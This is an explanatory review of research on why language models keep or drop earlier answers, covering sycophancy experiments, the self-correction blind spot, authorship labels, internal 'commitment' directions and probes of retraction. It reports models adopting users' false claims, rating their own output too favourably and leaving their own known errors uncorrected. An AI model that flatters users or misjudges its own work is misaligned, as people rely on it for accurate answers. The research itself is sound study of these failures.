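If models learn from any text in their context, this learning may also explain why they agree with a user's false claim. Many researchers explain sycophancy as approval-seeking, because training on human ratings rewards agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat the user's claim as information and give it too much weight.

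They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right and varied its source, which could be the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

The models adopted wrong answers from every type of source, and more often from sources that seemed more credible. Experts and reference works had far more influence than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy rate for that source. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's answer. A user who reported the result of a lookup tool influenced most models nearly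 as much as the tool itself.

To test whether the models' replies were aimed at pleasing the user, Shapira and colleagues varied who would see them. In one condition, the user would see the reply and could respond, while in the other, only a private grader would see it. They always told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both conditions.

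The models might have ignored the information about who would see their reply, so the researchers also asked them directly and had them choose between two bets, one of which paid out only if the user saw it. The experiment is evidence that the models weren't deliberately trying to please the user. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing that they acquired from training on human approval, since that could persist even when the user won't see the reply.

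Shapira and colleagues then added questions the models had got wrong, paired with claims that supported the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures rose to 27% and 98%. Opus was less sycophantic than Sonnet, but also less likely to accept correct information.

This difference might only mean that Opus was surer of its first answers, as the ignorance view would suggest. To allow for that, the researchers compared each model with itself, before and after they told it not to be sycophantic. The instruction mentioned only the user, but it also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources. Across the four models, the drop in following the user and the drop in following trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87. It was 0.90 in two open models, where the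 researchers also tried changing the internal activations directly.

In the same two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they identified 1,000 weights, out of the billions in each model, that contributed to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. On new questions with the same wording, Llama gave in to the user in 37.5% of cases, down from 57.4%. The models' general abilities changed little. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size instead made no difference.

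Removing the weights also made the models respond less to claims from reliable sources, whether those claims were right or wrong. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
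| User, correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

When Shapira and colleagues selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of them in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also among those they had found for sycophancy. The overlap was about 1% for weights involved in recalling facts, and 70 to 85% when they repeated the search for sycophancy with new examples. Sycophancy and the response to reliable sources therefore share some weights, but not all.

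### Does the author matter?

The main weakness of the ordinary-context view is that, at least in its simplest form, it predicts that the source of an answer makes no difference, and two studies found that it does. Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing the first answer made the model keep it only when the prompt presented that answer as the model's own.

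Supporters of the view can reply that models have learned to take the author into account. In the quiz example, two errors make a third more likely only if the same person is still writing. People also tend to repeat their own answers, so a model has to keep track of who said what to predict an interview well. A chat transcript labels its speakers, so the model can apply what it has learned to its own turns.

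The reply makes the view harder to refute. If every effect of authorship counts as something the model learned from text, then loyalty is one of the patterns a model can learn, and the ordinary-context view is no longer an alternative to the loyalty view.

The two views still differ in what they predict about other speakers. A model that has only learned that people repeat themselves should predict that a user will stick to an earlier answer about as firmly as the model sticks to its own. If the model sticks to its own answers more firmly than it predicts a user would, the cause must be something else, such as its training as an assistant.

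## Whether it matters that the answer is the model's own

Under both the ignorance view and the simplest form of the ordinary-context view, a model's own answers have no special influence. If the same text has a different effect when it is attributed to someone else, neither view is enough by itself. Kumaran and colleagues found such a difference when they told a model that its first answer was another model's. Other researchers have changed the attribution by moving text from one speaker's turn to another's, or by changing a few words in the prompt.

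### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. In one example, the question was "What is 1 + 1?" and the error was "The answer is 3." The model objected and answered 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the error, it stopped there without correcting it.

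The benchmark has 286 very easy questions like this one. It also has 1,313 school mathematics problems, for which GPT-4.1 wrote solutions with a mistake in them, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model had made by itself. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer in 90% of cases when the error is in the user's message and in 30% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot score is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. A score of 0 means the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. The division adjusts for problems the model can't solve in either case, so ignorance of the answer can't explain a high score.

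The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that didn't reason before replying. Tsui also tested four models on logic and on keeping track of objects, and their blind spot averaged 62.8%. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer in the main tests. For the last three rows, Tsui added a word after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue.

| Location of the error | Very easy questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
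|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| Model's reply, then "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| Model's reply, then "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but didn't do so on their own. However, "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, and it prevents the model from ending its reply there. Every reply in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often the same word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

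The averages hide large differences between models. On the very easy questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from fewer than 1%. On the harder mathematics, Qwen3-14B recovered from 25%. One possible reason is that "The answer is 3." already looks like a complete reply, so the most natural continuation is to stop.

Most closed models don't let developers write the start of a reply, but Tsui tested two from Anthropic that did. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet answered nearly all of the very easy questions correctly when the error was the user's, but only 43% when it was in Sonnet's own reply. Researchers can't run the test in this form on Anthropic's newer models, which reject prewritten openings.

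### Errors the model really made

None of these errors came from the model under test. Using the model's own mistakes would be more realistic, but the formula would no longer work. A mistake would be collected only if the model finished its reply without correcting it, so accuracy with the error in the model's reply would be 0 by construction. The blind spot would then be 1 for any model that can fix even one of the errors when the user presents it.

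Tsui instead showed three small Llama and Qwen models their own errors in a user's message and measured how many they corrected. They corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the set of questions. On one collection of mathematics problems, the share rose to between 10% and 13% when Tsui left out the hardest ones.

Tsui treats these figures as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had enough knowledge to catch. Even this minimum may be slightly too high, because a model can get the right answer by luck when a question is asked again in a different form. The other 90% or so are ambiguous, since the model may have lacked the knowledge or may have had it and failed to use it in both cases.

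The same kind of model corrects most planted errors in a user's message but few of its own because an experimenter can plant errors in problems the model finds easy, while its own errors occur mostly where its knowledge is poor. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use, where ignorance probably plays a much larger part.

### The word "your"

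Tsui's test changes both where the error appears and who its author is. In Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas, the planted position always appeared in the user's message, in a sentence such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3", and only who it was attributed to changed. The table shows how often each model adopted the position.

| Model | "Your" answer | "The user's" answer | "Another AI assistant's" answer |
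|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

Wang and Koch count the first three models as older and the other five as newer, although Phi-4 came out before DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap between the model's own answer and another AI's was 31 to 74 percentage points in the older group and 5 to 27 in the newer one. The gap between the model's own answer and the user's reached 47 points in the older group and 28 in the newer one. Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4 showed no gap of this second kind, so they gave the user's supposed answer as much weight as their own.

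To find out which words caused the effect, the researchers varied "Note that" and "your" separately, using 20 of the dilemmas and four models. When they used neither, they told the models only that "an earlier response" had chosen the position. Across the four models combined, removing "your" made them adopt the position significantly less often, while removing only "Note that" had no significant effect.

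The models behaved quite differently, however. GPT-4o adopted the position in 81% of cases with both phrases, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither. It therefore needed both, although the 81% comes from just 31 trials. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to raise adoption from 10% with neither phrase to 36%. The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

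The five newer models adopted a position more often when the prompt told them to consider it and evaluate it carefully than when the prompt presented it as their previous answer. GPT-5.4 adopted it in 85% of cases with the first prompt and 12% with the second. The three older models were influenced more by the supposed previous answer.

### Arguments labelled as the model's own

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested a similar label on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which have correct answers. They had each model write an argument for a wrong option. In a new conversation, the model answered the question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again. The argument either had no stated author or came with a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question.

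The note made all seven models give up correct answers more often. On average, they did so in 48.7% of cases without the note and 55.7% with it.

| Model | No stated author | Labelled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
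| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly every answer even without the note, so the note could hardly raise its rate. This ceiling doesn't explain all the differences between models, because the note's effect also differed in log-odds. It was 1.00 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.06 for Gemma.

The loyalty view doesn't clearly predict this result, because the model had two answers it could treat as its own. It had just given the correct one, and the note attributed the wrong one to an earlier session. If the model favored the answer in its own turn, it should have kept that answer regardless of who wrote the argument.

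Besides naming an author, the note also implied that the model had previously reached a different conclusion on the same question. That would be a reason for doubt if it were true, but the researchers had instructed the model to argue for that option. They also didn't test a note that named another model or a person as the author, so some of the effect may come from naming any source.

### What else changes with the author

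Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate the same output more favourably when it is presented as their own, most of all when they did produce it. Unlike the other studies here, their experiments vary the apparent author and the true author separately. The table compares the designs.

| Study | How the prompt signals authorship | Who wrote the text | What else could explain the effect |
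|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui | Text is in the model's reply or the user's message | Mostly other models or the researcher | Being partway through a reply |
| Wang and Koch | "Your", "the user's" or "another AI assistant's" | The researchers | How reliable each source seems |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | A note names the model, or there is no note | The model, under instruction | Having any named source |
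| Khullar and colleagues | Place in the conversation or explicit wording | The model itself or others | Familiar style together with the model's turn |

The main difficulty in interpreting the blind spot is role markers, which label the speaker of each turn. Tsui's two conditions differ in both the marker and what the model has to do next. A user's message that contains a question and a wrong answer invites a correction, whereas a model that finds the error in its own reply has to interrupt itself. The design can't separate these factors, so Tsui describes the effect as one of conversational role, not authorship.

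Researchers can avoid this problem by placing the text in a completed turn and having the user ask the same follow-up question about it in both conditions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with their confidence ratings, and models were still more confident in answers from their own turn. Researchers can also leave the text in the user's message and change only its stated author, as Wang and Koch did. Their results show that the stated author can matter even when the role marker stays the same.

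Yet Khullar and colleagues found that merely stating who had written an output did little to change a model's rating of it. Different kinds of question may explain the disagreement, since a model's earlier judgment is more relevant to a moral dilemma than to whether code is correct. The models and prompts also differed, so the two results needn't conflict.

A planted answer may also be text the model would rarely write. Khullar and colleagues compared a model's ratings of the same output in its own turn and in a user's message. The bias towards text in the model's own turn was usually strongest when the model had written that text, so placement doesn't simply make every rating equally more generous. A misconception that the model holds in both conditions can't explain the bias either, because it would affect both ratings. Studies that use only planted text may therefore underestimate how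 much a model favours answers it really gave.

Models might recognise their own style, for example because they assign an especially high probability to their own wording. Nikeghbal and colleagues partly tested this by also showing models unlabelled arguments by other models. Among the longest arguments, models gave up their answer in 50.2% of cases when the argument was their own and 48.6% when it was another model's. On average, then, a familiar style made unlabelled arguments little more persuasive.

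Some models did differ. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to 72% of its own arguments and 62% of those by other models, while Llama-3.3-70B gave in to 79% of its own and 83% of the others. But some models write more persuasive arguments than others, so these gaps don't measure recognition alone. The results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that style may still matter when the text also appears in the model's own turn. But style can't be necessary for every authorship effect, because the answers Wang and Koch attributed to the model were single digits, which have no recognisable style.

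A label can also affect how reliable an answer seems, and Shapira and colleagues found that apparent reliability matters even after a model has answered correctly. A model might treat "your previous answer" as information from a fairly reliable source, which could be reasonable if that answer followed long reasoning no longer in the context. To test whether the model instead favours the answer because it is its own, researchers could tell it that its earlier answers and another model's are equally accurate. If it still favoured its own, a difference in apparent reliability would be a less likely explanation.

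Finally, models may have learned from training that assistants seldom take back what they say. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in training examples. In five common datasets for ordinary chat models, at least half of the examples contained no such words. In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

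Attribution experiments can't easily distinguish this habit from loyalty, because both would make a model less willing to correct itself. Changing the training is more informative. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot fell by 76%. On the very easy questions, it recovered from 62% of errors in its own reply, up from 14%, though its accuracy with the user's errors fell from 80% to 68%. The model also improved on the mathematics problems, although fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

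This supports an explanation based on training, but it doesn't rule out causes in how the model processes text, which *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) investigates. Models that reason before replying had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some corrected errors in their own reply more often than errors in the user's message. But reasoning didn't remove the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, so a model may be able to correct an unfinished reply and still judge its completed work too favourably.

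## What happens inside the model when it reads its own answer

A model may repeat its earlier answer because it lacks the fact, favours its own words or is continuing a pattern. The reply looks the same in each case, but the computation behind it could differ. In open models, researchers can record and change that computation.

For every token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer uses this list and adds to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an earlier answer can influence a later one only through them. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the computation and see what changes.

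### Changing one word

Armstrong studied 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The test covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes-or-no questions about each. The questions about chess, for example, were whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, and dangerous. Asking every pair of questions about each topic in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs. In the main version, Armstrong prompted the models to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey.

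Each pair appeared in two conversations, one with "Yes" as the model's first answer and one with "No". Armstrong uses the term "coupling" for the resulting difference in the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question.

Suppose a model has said that chess is a sport, and then gives a probability of 0.4 that it is physically demanding. If it has said that chess is not a sport, the probability is 0.2. The log-odds are −0.41 and −1.39, so the coupling is 0.98. Coupling can also be negative. If the second question is whether chess is mainly a hobby, and the probability of Yes is 0.5 after a first Yes and 0.7 after a first No, the coupling is −0.85. (These numbers are invented.)

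A model that just copied its last word would have positive coupling for every pair, but only Qwen3-0.6B showed this pattern. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, coupling was positive for fewer than half of the pairs.

Some negative coupling is reasonable, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, coupling was positive for only 12% of pairs. About a sixth of all pairs ask whether a social group has two good qualities, such as being honest and being trustworthy, so for some of these, crediting the group with one good quality must have made the model less likely to credit it with the other. Armstrong calls the effect self-commitment, but a respondent who wanted to be consistent would not answer this way.

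### A shared direction

To find where the first answer affects the model's internal state, Armstrong compared the residual stream at the answer token after "Yes" and after "No". Each is a list of numbers, and Armstrong calls the difference between them the commitment direction for that question.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). If answering Yes to "Is chess a sport?" and to "Is chess physically demanding?" changes the residual stream in similar ways, the cosine similarity between the two changes is high.

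This similarity predicted the coupling between questions, even though Armstrong computed each direction without using the other question. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling was 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model, where 1 would mean that the pairs rank in the same order on both measures. Similar wording might explain some of this, but the correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for wording and for similar internal states before the answer.

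The directions for different questions also shared a large component. Armstrong averaged them into one direction per model and ablated it across a range of layers by setting the residual stream's value along that direction to its usual level in ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in every model. In the instruction-tuned models, ablating a random direction instead left at least 75%.

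This is strong evidence that the effect runs through a single direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents commitment. The direction was constructed to separate "the last answer was Yes" from "the last answer was No". Armstrong also removed it at every token, including those of the second question, so the ablation could have disturbed how the model answers yes-or-no questions in general. It clearly did in three small models, where 22% to 40% of answers to single questions switched between Yes and No even in a gentler version that left the first token of the conversation alone. In the other 16 models, at least 90% of these answers stayed the same, so the direction is probably more specific to the earlier answer in those models.

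The experiment also never has the user give the first answer, so Armstrong's results can't show whether it matters who wrote it. If a user's "Yes, chess is a sport" changed the model's state along the same direction and had the same effect on the next question, the ordinary-context view would explain the coupling without any loyalty. If the user's answer had less effect, that would suggest authorship matters.

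### Size, training and the prompt

Armstrong found the same basic structure in small and large models, but the direction's effect on the second answer varied widely. To measure this effect, Armstrong pushed the residual stream a fixed distance toward Yes at the first answer and checked which way the second answer moved. The table compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions.

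| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions on which the push toward Yes made Yes less likely | Coupling carried by the top ten attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 93% | 0% | 124% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% | 106% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% | 134% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% | 69% |
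| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 96% | 124% |

Figures above 100% in the last column mean that the remaining heads pushed the other way.

The base models come closest to simple repetition, which would be expected if they learned from text in which one yes tends to follow another. They also show that a model can be influenced by its earlier answer without being trained as an assistant. Instruction tuning made positive coupling less common in all three families, so it didn't simply teach these models to be more consistent. This may not hold generally, because the sample includes only three base models.

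In larger models, the coupling is spread across more attention heads. The top ten heads accounted for all of it in the three smallest instruction-tuned models but only 28% to 40% in those with 70 billion parameters or more. Similarity between directions also predicted coupling better in larger models. But the effect did not steadily grow or shrink with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the first answer changed the probability of Yes on the second question by an average of 14 percentage points in the smallest model and 12 in the largest.

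A different prompt could reverse the effect. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant, rather than an adult taking a survey, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that had carried the coupling under the survey prompt counteracted it under the assistant prompt. In the five other models Armstrong tested this way, most of the same heads mattered under both prompts.

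The reversal could happen because the model has learned how different speakers behave, though it isn't obvious why a survey respondent would so often follow a Yes with a No. Ignorance can't explain the reversal, because the model has the same knowledge of chess or nurses under both prompts. A fixed tendency to stick to earlier answers can't explain it either.

### Does the effect depend on knowledge?

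If the ignorance view is right, an earlier answer should have little influence on a question the model can already answer. Armstrong grouped the pairs by the model's confidence in its second answer when it saw only the second question. Ablating the shared direction left an average of 6% of the coupling in each of the three groups: confidence below 0.90, between 0.90 and 0.99, and above 0.99.

The result means that the same direction carries the effect at every level of confidence. It doesn't show that the effect is equally strong at every level, because the 6% is a share of the coupling each group started with. A group with an average coupling of 0.2 and another with an average of 2 could both have 6% left. Armstrong doesn't report how large the effect is at each level.

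The two smallest models were both usually unsure of the second answer, with confidence below 0.90 for 88% of pairs in Qwen2.5-0.5B and nearly all pairs in Qwen3-0.6B. Yet the first answer changed the probability of Yes by an average of 14 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 71 in Qwen3-0.6B. Uncertainty may make a shift possible, but it doesn't determine its size.

Confidence is also a poor measure of knowledge here. Whether hamsters are cute or most bankers are overpaid is largely a matter of opinion, and a model that is 99% sure of its opinion may know no more than a less confident one. A better test of the ignorance view would use factual questions, including some the model can answer and some it can't.

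### The model's own text and planted text

Armstrong planted all the first answers in the experiment. In every pair, the model was less likely to give at least one of the answers, and sometimes would almost never give it. This would matter if models could tell planted answers from their own.

G. and Lindsey found that models can recognize their own answers, at least to some degree. They collected answers to the same 20 prompts from five instruction-tuned models, then had each model read all the answers and predict every next token. Each model was most certain of the next token when reading its own answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. The base version of that model was no more certain when reading its instruction-tuned counterpart's answers than when reading other models' answers. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion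 parameters and grew with size.

In OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the effect appeared after the model had trained on example replies. At that stage, it occurred only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After training on people's preferences between replies, it also occurred when the text was outside that turn.

Some of this may be a response to predictable text. A model's own wording is usually predictable to it, and when G. and Lindsey changed a model's activations to indicate less surprise, its predictions of what came next became more certain. Even in base models, predictions become more certain after a run of predictable tokens. A model could therefore react differently to its own text without representing that it is the author.

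Other experiments suggest that a model can also check the text against what it was about to say. When an instruction-tuned model is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it usually settles on a topic before writing its first word. When G. and Lindsey started the model's reply with "Haggis is", the model was less certain for the rest of the reply than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model was more certain when its reply started this way, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what could follow.

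They then asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the start of its reply. When someone had, the model gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five subject areas. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the user's open question with those for a question about the planted topic, such as haggis. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four subjects. The model had apparently compared the planted words with a plan it had stored while reading the question.

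*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with the out-of-place reply "bread". The model afterwards said the word was an accident, but when researchers added a pattern representing bread to its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional.

These findings count against the simplest ordinary-context view, on which a model treats all text alike. They don't show that a model is loyal to its earlier answers, because it can be more certain of the next word without defending what it said before. G. and Lindsey also found that the explicit check uses a different mechanism from the automatic change in certainty. The model seems to run this check only when someone asks, so in an ordinary conversation it may never check whether an earlier answer was planted.

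### Errors the model could have caught

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that models had actually given, rather than planted ones, and tested how often the models took them back without being asked. They call this retraction.

In one set of questions, the model had to name a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. In another, it had to name a child of a given person, such as a child of Joe Jackson. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the first example, Yang and Jia asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

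They then put the answer back in the model's turn and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces and 15% of those about children. Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B retracted even fewer. Llama 3.1 70B retracted just over half of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces.

Yang and Jia considered two explanations. The model might take the wrong answer to be true at that moment, or it might register that the answer is false and keep it anyway. To distinguish them, they trained probes on 2,400 right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions, and treated the probes' output as a measure of what the model believes just after it answers.

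The probes often rated a model's wrong answers as true, even though the model could contradict those answers when asked separately. The probes predicted retraction much better than correctness, and the model was more likely to take back an answer that a probe rated as false.

Ordinary measures of uncertainty barely predicted retraction. For Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and Jia tested the spread of the model's token probabilities, how often it gave the same answer in five attempts, and how varied the five answers were. The AUCs were between 0.505 and 0.533, where 0.5 is guessing. Retraction seems to result from the model representing its answer as false, and a model can be unsure of an answer without doing that.

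### Steering belief

To test whether the internal signs of belief cause retraction, Yang and Jia changed them directly, using a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference in activations between right and wrong trivia answers, then added or subtracted it at the last token of the model's answer. The table shows how many wrong answers each model retracted.

| Model | Questions | No steering | Steered toward "false" | Steered toward "true" |
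|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Profession and birthplace | 26% | 93% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Children | 15% | 77% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Profession and birthplace | 11% | 84% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Children | 3% | 70% | 0.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | Profession and birthplace | 13% | 76% | 0.2% |
| Olmo2-7B | Children | 2% | 74% | 0% |

Steering controlled whether a model retracted, but it didn't make the model better at recognising errors. When Yang and Jia steered Llama toward "false" on the profession and birthplace questions, the model also retracted nearly nine in ten of its correct answers.

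Part of the effect depended on whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama stopped right after the name in 74% of these cases, so it wrote nothing further that could expose a mistake. Steering toward "false" cut this to 0.2%, and the model often went on to mention where the person was born. Adding the word "is" after the name, which forces the model to continue, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. On the questions about children, the added word made no real difference.

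That resembles the effect of adding "Wait" in Tsui's tests of the self-correction blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* proposes a mathematical explanation of the blind spot, in which a model's own errors grow as they pass through its internal states. The argument fails because the model processes its own errors and the user's errors as tokens in the same way, so the proposed growth factor applies equally to both.

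Steering still changed the result even when the model had to continue, so Yang and Jia looked for the cause in the attention heads. A head determines how much weight to give each earlier token and what information to take from it. They copied the weights and the information separately from a steered Llama into an unsteered one, with "is" added after the answer. On the profession and birthplace questions, copying the weights raised retraction only from 57% to 59%, while copying the information raised it to 98%. The model was already attending to its answer, and retraction depended on whether the information it took from there marked the answer as true or false.

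Steering also had some effect on arithmetic. Yang and Jia took 188 school mathematics problems that Llama had got wrong and steered it toward "false" around its first mistake. It then solved 38% of them. When they steered it toward "true", it solved 18%, so some of the improvement probably came from disturbing the calculation, regardless of direction.

### Ignorance or loyalty?

Plain ignorance doesn't easily explain Yang and Jia's results, because they kept only errors that the model could contradict. But a model may fail to use a fact when producing an answer, even if it can use that fact to catch the error later. For example, it may give Clinton's birthplace correctly when asked about Clinton, but fail to use that fact when asked for a politician from New York. Ignorance could still explain the results if it includes failing to recall something at the right moment.

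The results are also evidence against the idea that models often recognise their answers as false but deliberately stand by them. If they did, the probes should have rated many of the uncorrected answers as false. The results don't rule out that giving an answer makes a model more inclined to take it as true, without any deliberate choice. To detect that effect, researchers would need to compare the probe's ratings of the same answer in the model's turn and in the user's message. Yang and Jia probed the answers only in the model's turn.

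The model might also have rated these answers highly before giving them. Models tend to give answers that they would rate as likely to be true, so a collection of their mistakes will include many such answers. The high ratings may therefore reflect why the model gave those answers, rather than an effect of having given them.

"Belief" is also an uncertain label for what the probes measure. They were trained on short trivia answers, half of them wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, and may partly measure how plausible an answer looks. They also predicted retraction less well in Llama 3.1 70B than in the smaller models.

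An experiment by Yang and Jia suggests that models can learn through further training to use what they know when judging their own answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to state after each answer whether it was correct. On new questions about professions and birthplaces, the model rejected 85% of its wrong answers, and 78% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The original probes, without retraining, also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The training had therefore changed how the model represented its answers internally, as well as what it wrote after them.

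## Whether the shift can flag wrong answers

If models reacted differently to their right and wrong answers, people could use those reactions to look for errors without an answer key. But it isn't clear which reaction would suggest an error. Gemma never changed its answer when Kumaran and colleagues asked again with the answer visible and gave no advice. Vo and colleagues, however, found that models often change their answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and the researchers treat these changes as a warning sign.

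### Thirty random digits

B-score is an answer's frequency in 30 separate conversations minus its frequency over 30 turns of one conversation. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random digit in separate conversations, it chose 7 in about 70% of cases, 4 in 25%, and 5 or 6 in the rest. When it could see its earlier answers, the share of 7s fell to about 10%, which is what each digit would get in an even spread.

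The B-score of 7 is therefore 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If every digit came up in 10% of the turns, 4 would have a B-score of 0.15, and 0, which GPT-4o never chose in separate conversations, would have −0.10.

A model that counted from 0 to 9 three times would give each digit 10% of the time, so an even spread doesn't mean that the digits are random. But the result shows that GPT-4o can spread its choices if it can see its earlier ones. It also shows that a high B-score need not indicate an error, since 7 is a good answer to a request for a random digit.

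The full test covered eight models and 36 questions. Some asked for random choices or opinions, and others had a single right answer that was either easy (the only even prime digit) or hard (the 50th decimal digit of pi). When models could see their earlier answers, they gave their most common answer much less often on random questions, slightly less often on hard questions and opinions, and about as often on easy questions. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-4o's bias, as measured by B-score, fell by 41% on random questions, 27% on opinions, 15% on hard questions and 6% on easy ones. They explain that models are confident on easy questions and choose among several plausible answers on hard ones.

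This partly supports the ignorance view, because the models' guesses were less stable than the answers they knew. But that view also predicts that an unsure model will move toward an answer in its context, and these models moved away. The loyalty view fits the results less well, since it predicts that models will repeat themselves.

### What a repeated question implies

Someone who keeps asking for a random digit presumably wants variety, but a person who is asked a factual question again may conclude that their first answer was wrong. A model trained on human conversations could make the same inference, so it may change its answer because it was asked again, and the change may not show how much it knew.

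If so, the wording of the follow-up should matter. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models another attempt at mathematics and programming problems they had got wrong, with the failed answer still in context. The models repeated the wrong answer in 62.8% of cases without feedback, and in 35.9% when told that it was wrong and, for programs, which tests had failed.

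Training also affects whether a model changes its answer. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems in a single attempt. When asked to try again after a failure, they gave identical wrong answers across several turns in nearly 70% of cases. In the paper's example, the pre-trained model revised its answer from turn to turn. The single-attempt models had never been rewarded for a second try, so their repetition is weak evidence of what they know or of a bias toward their own earlier answers.

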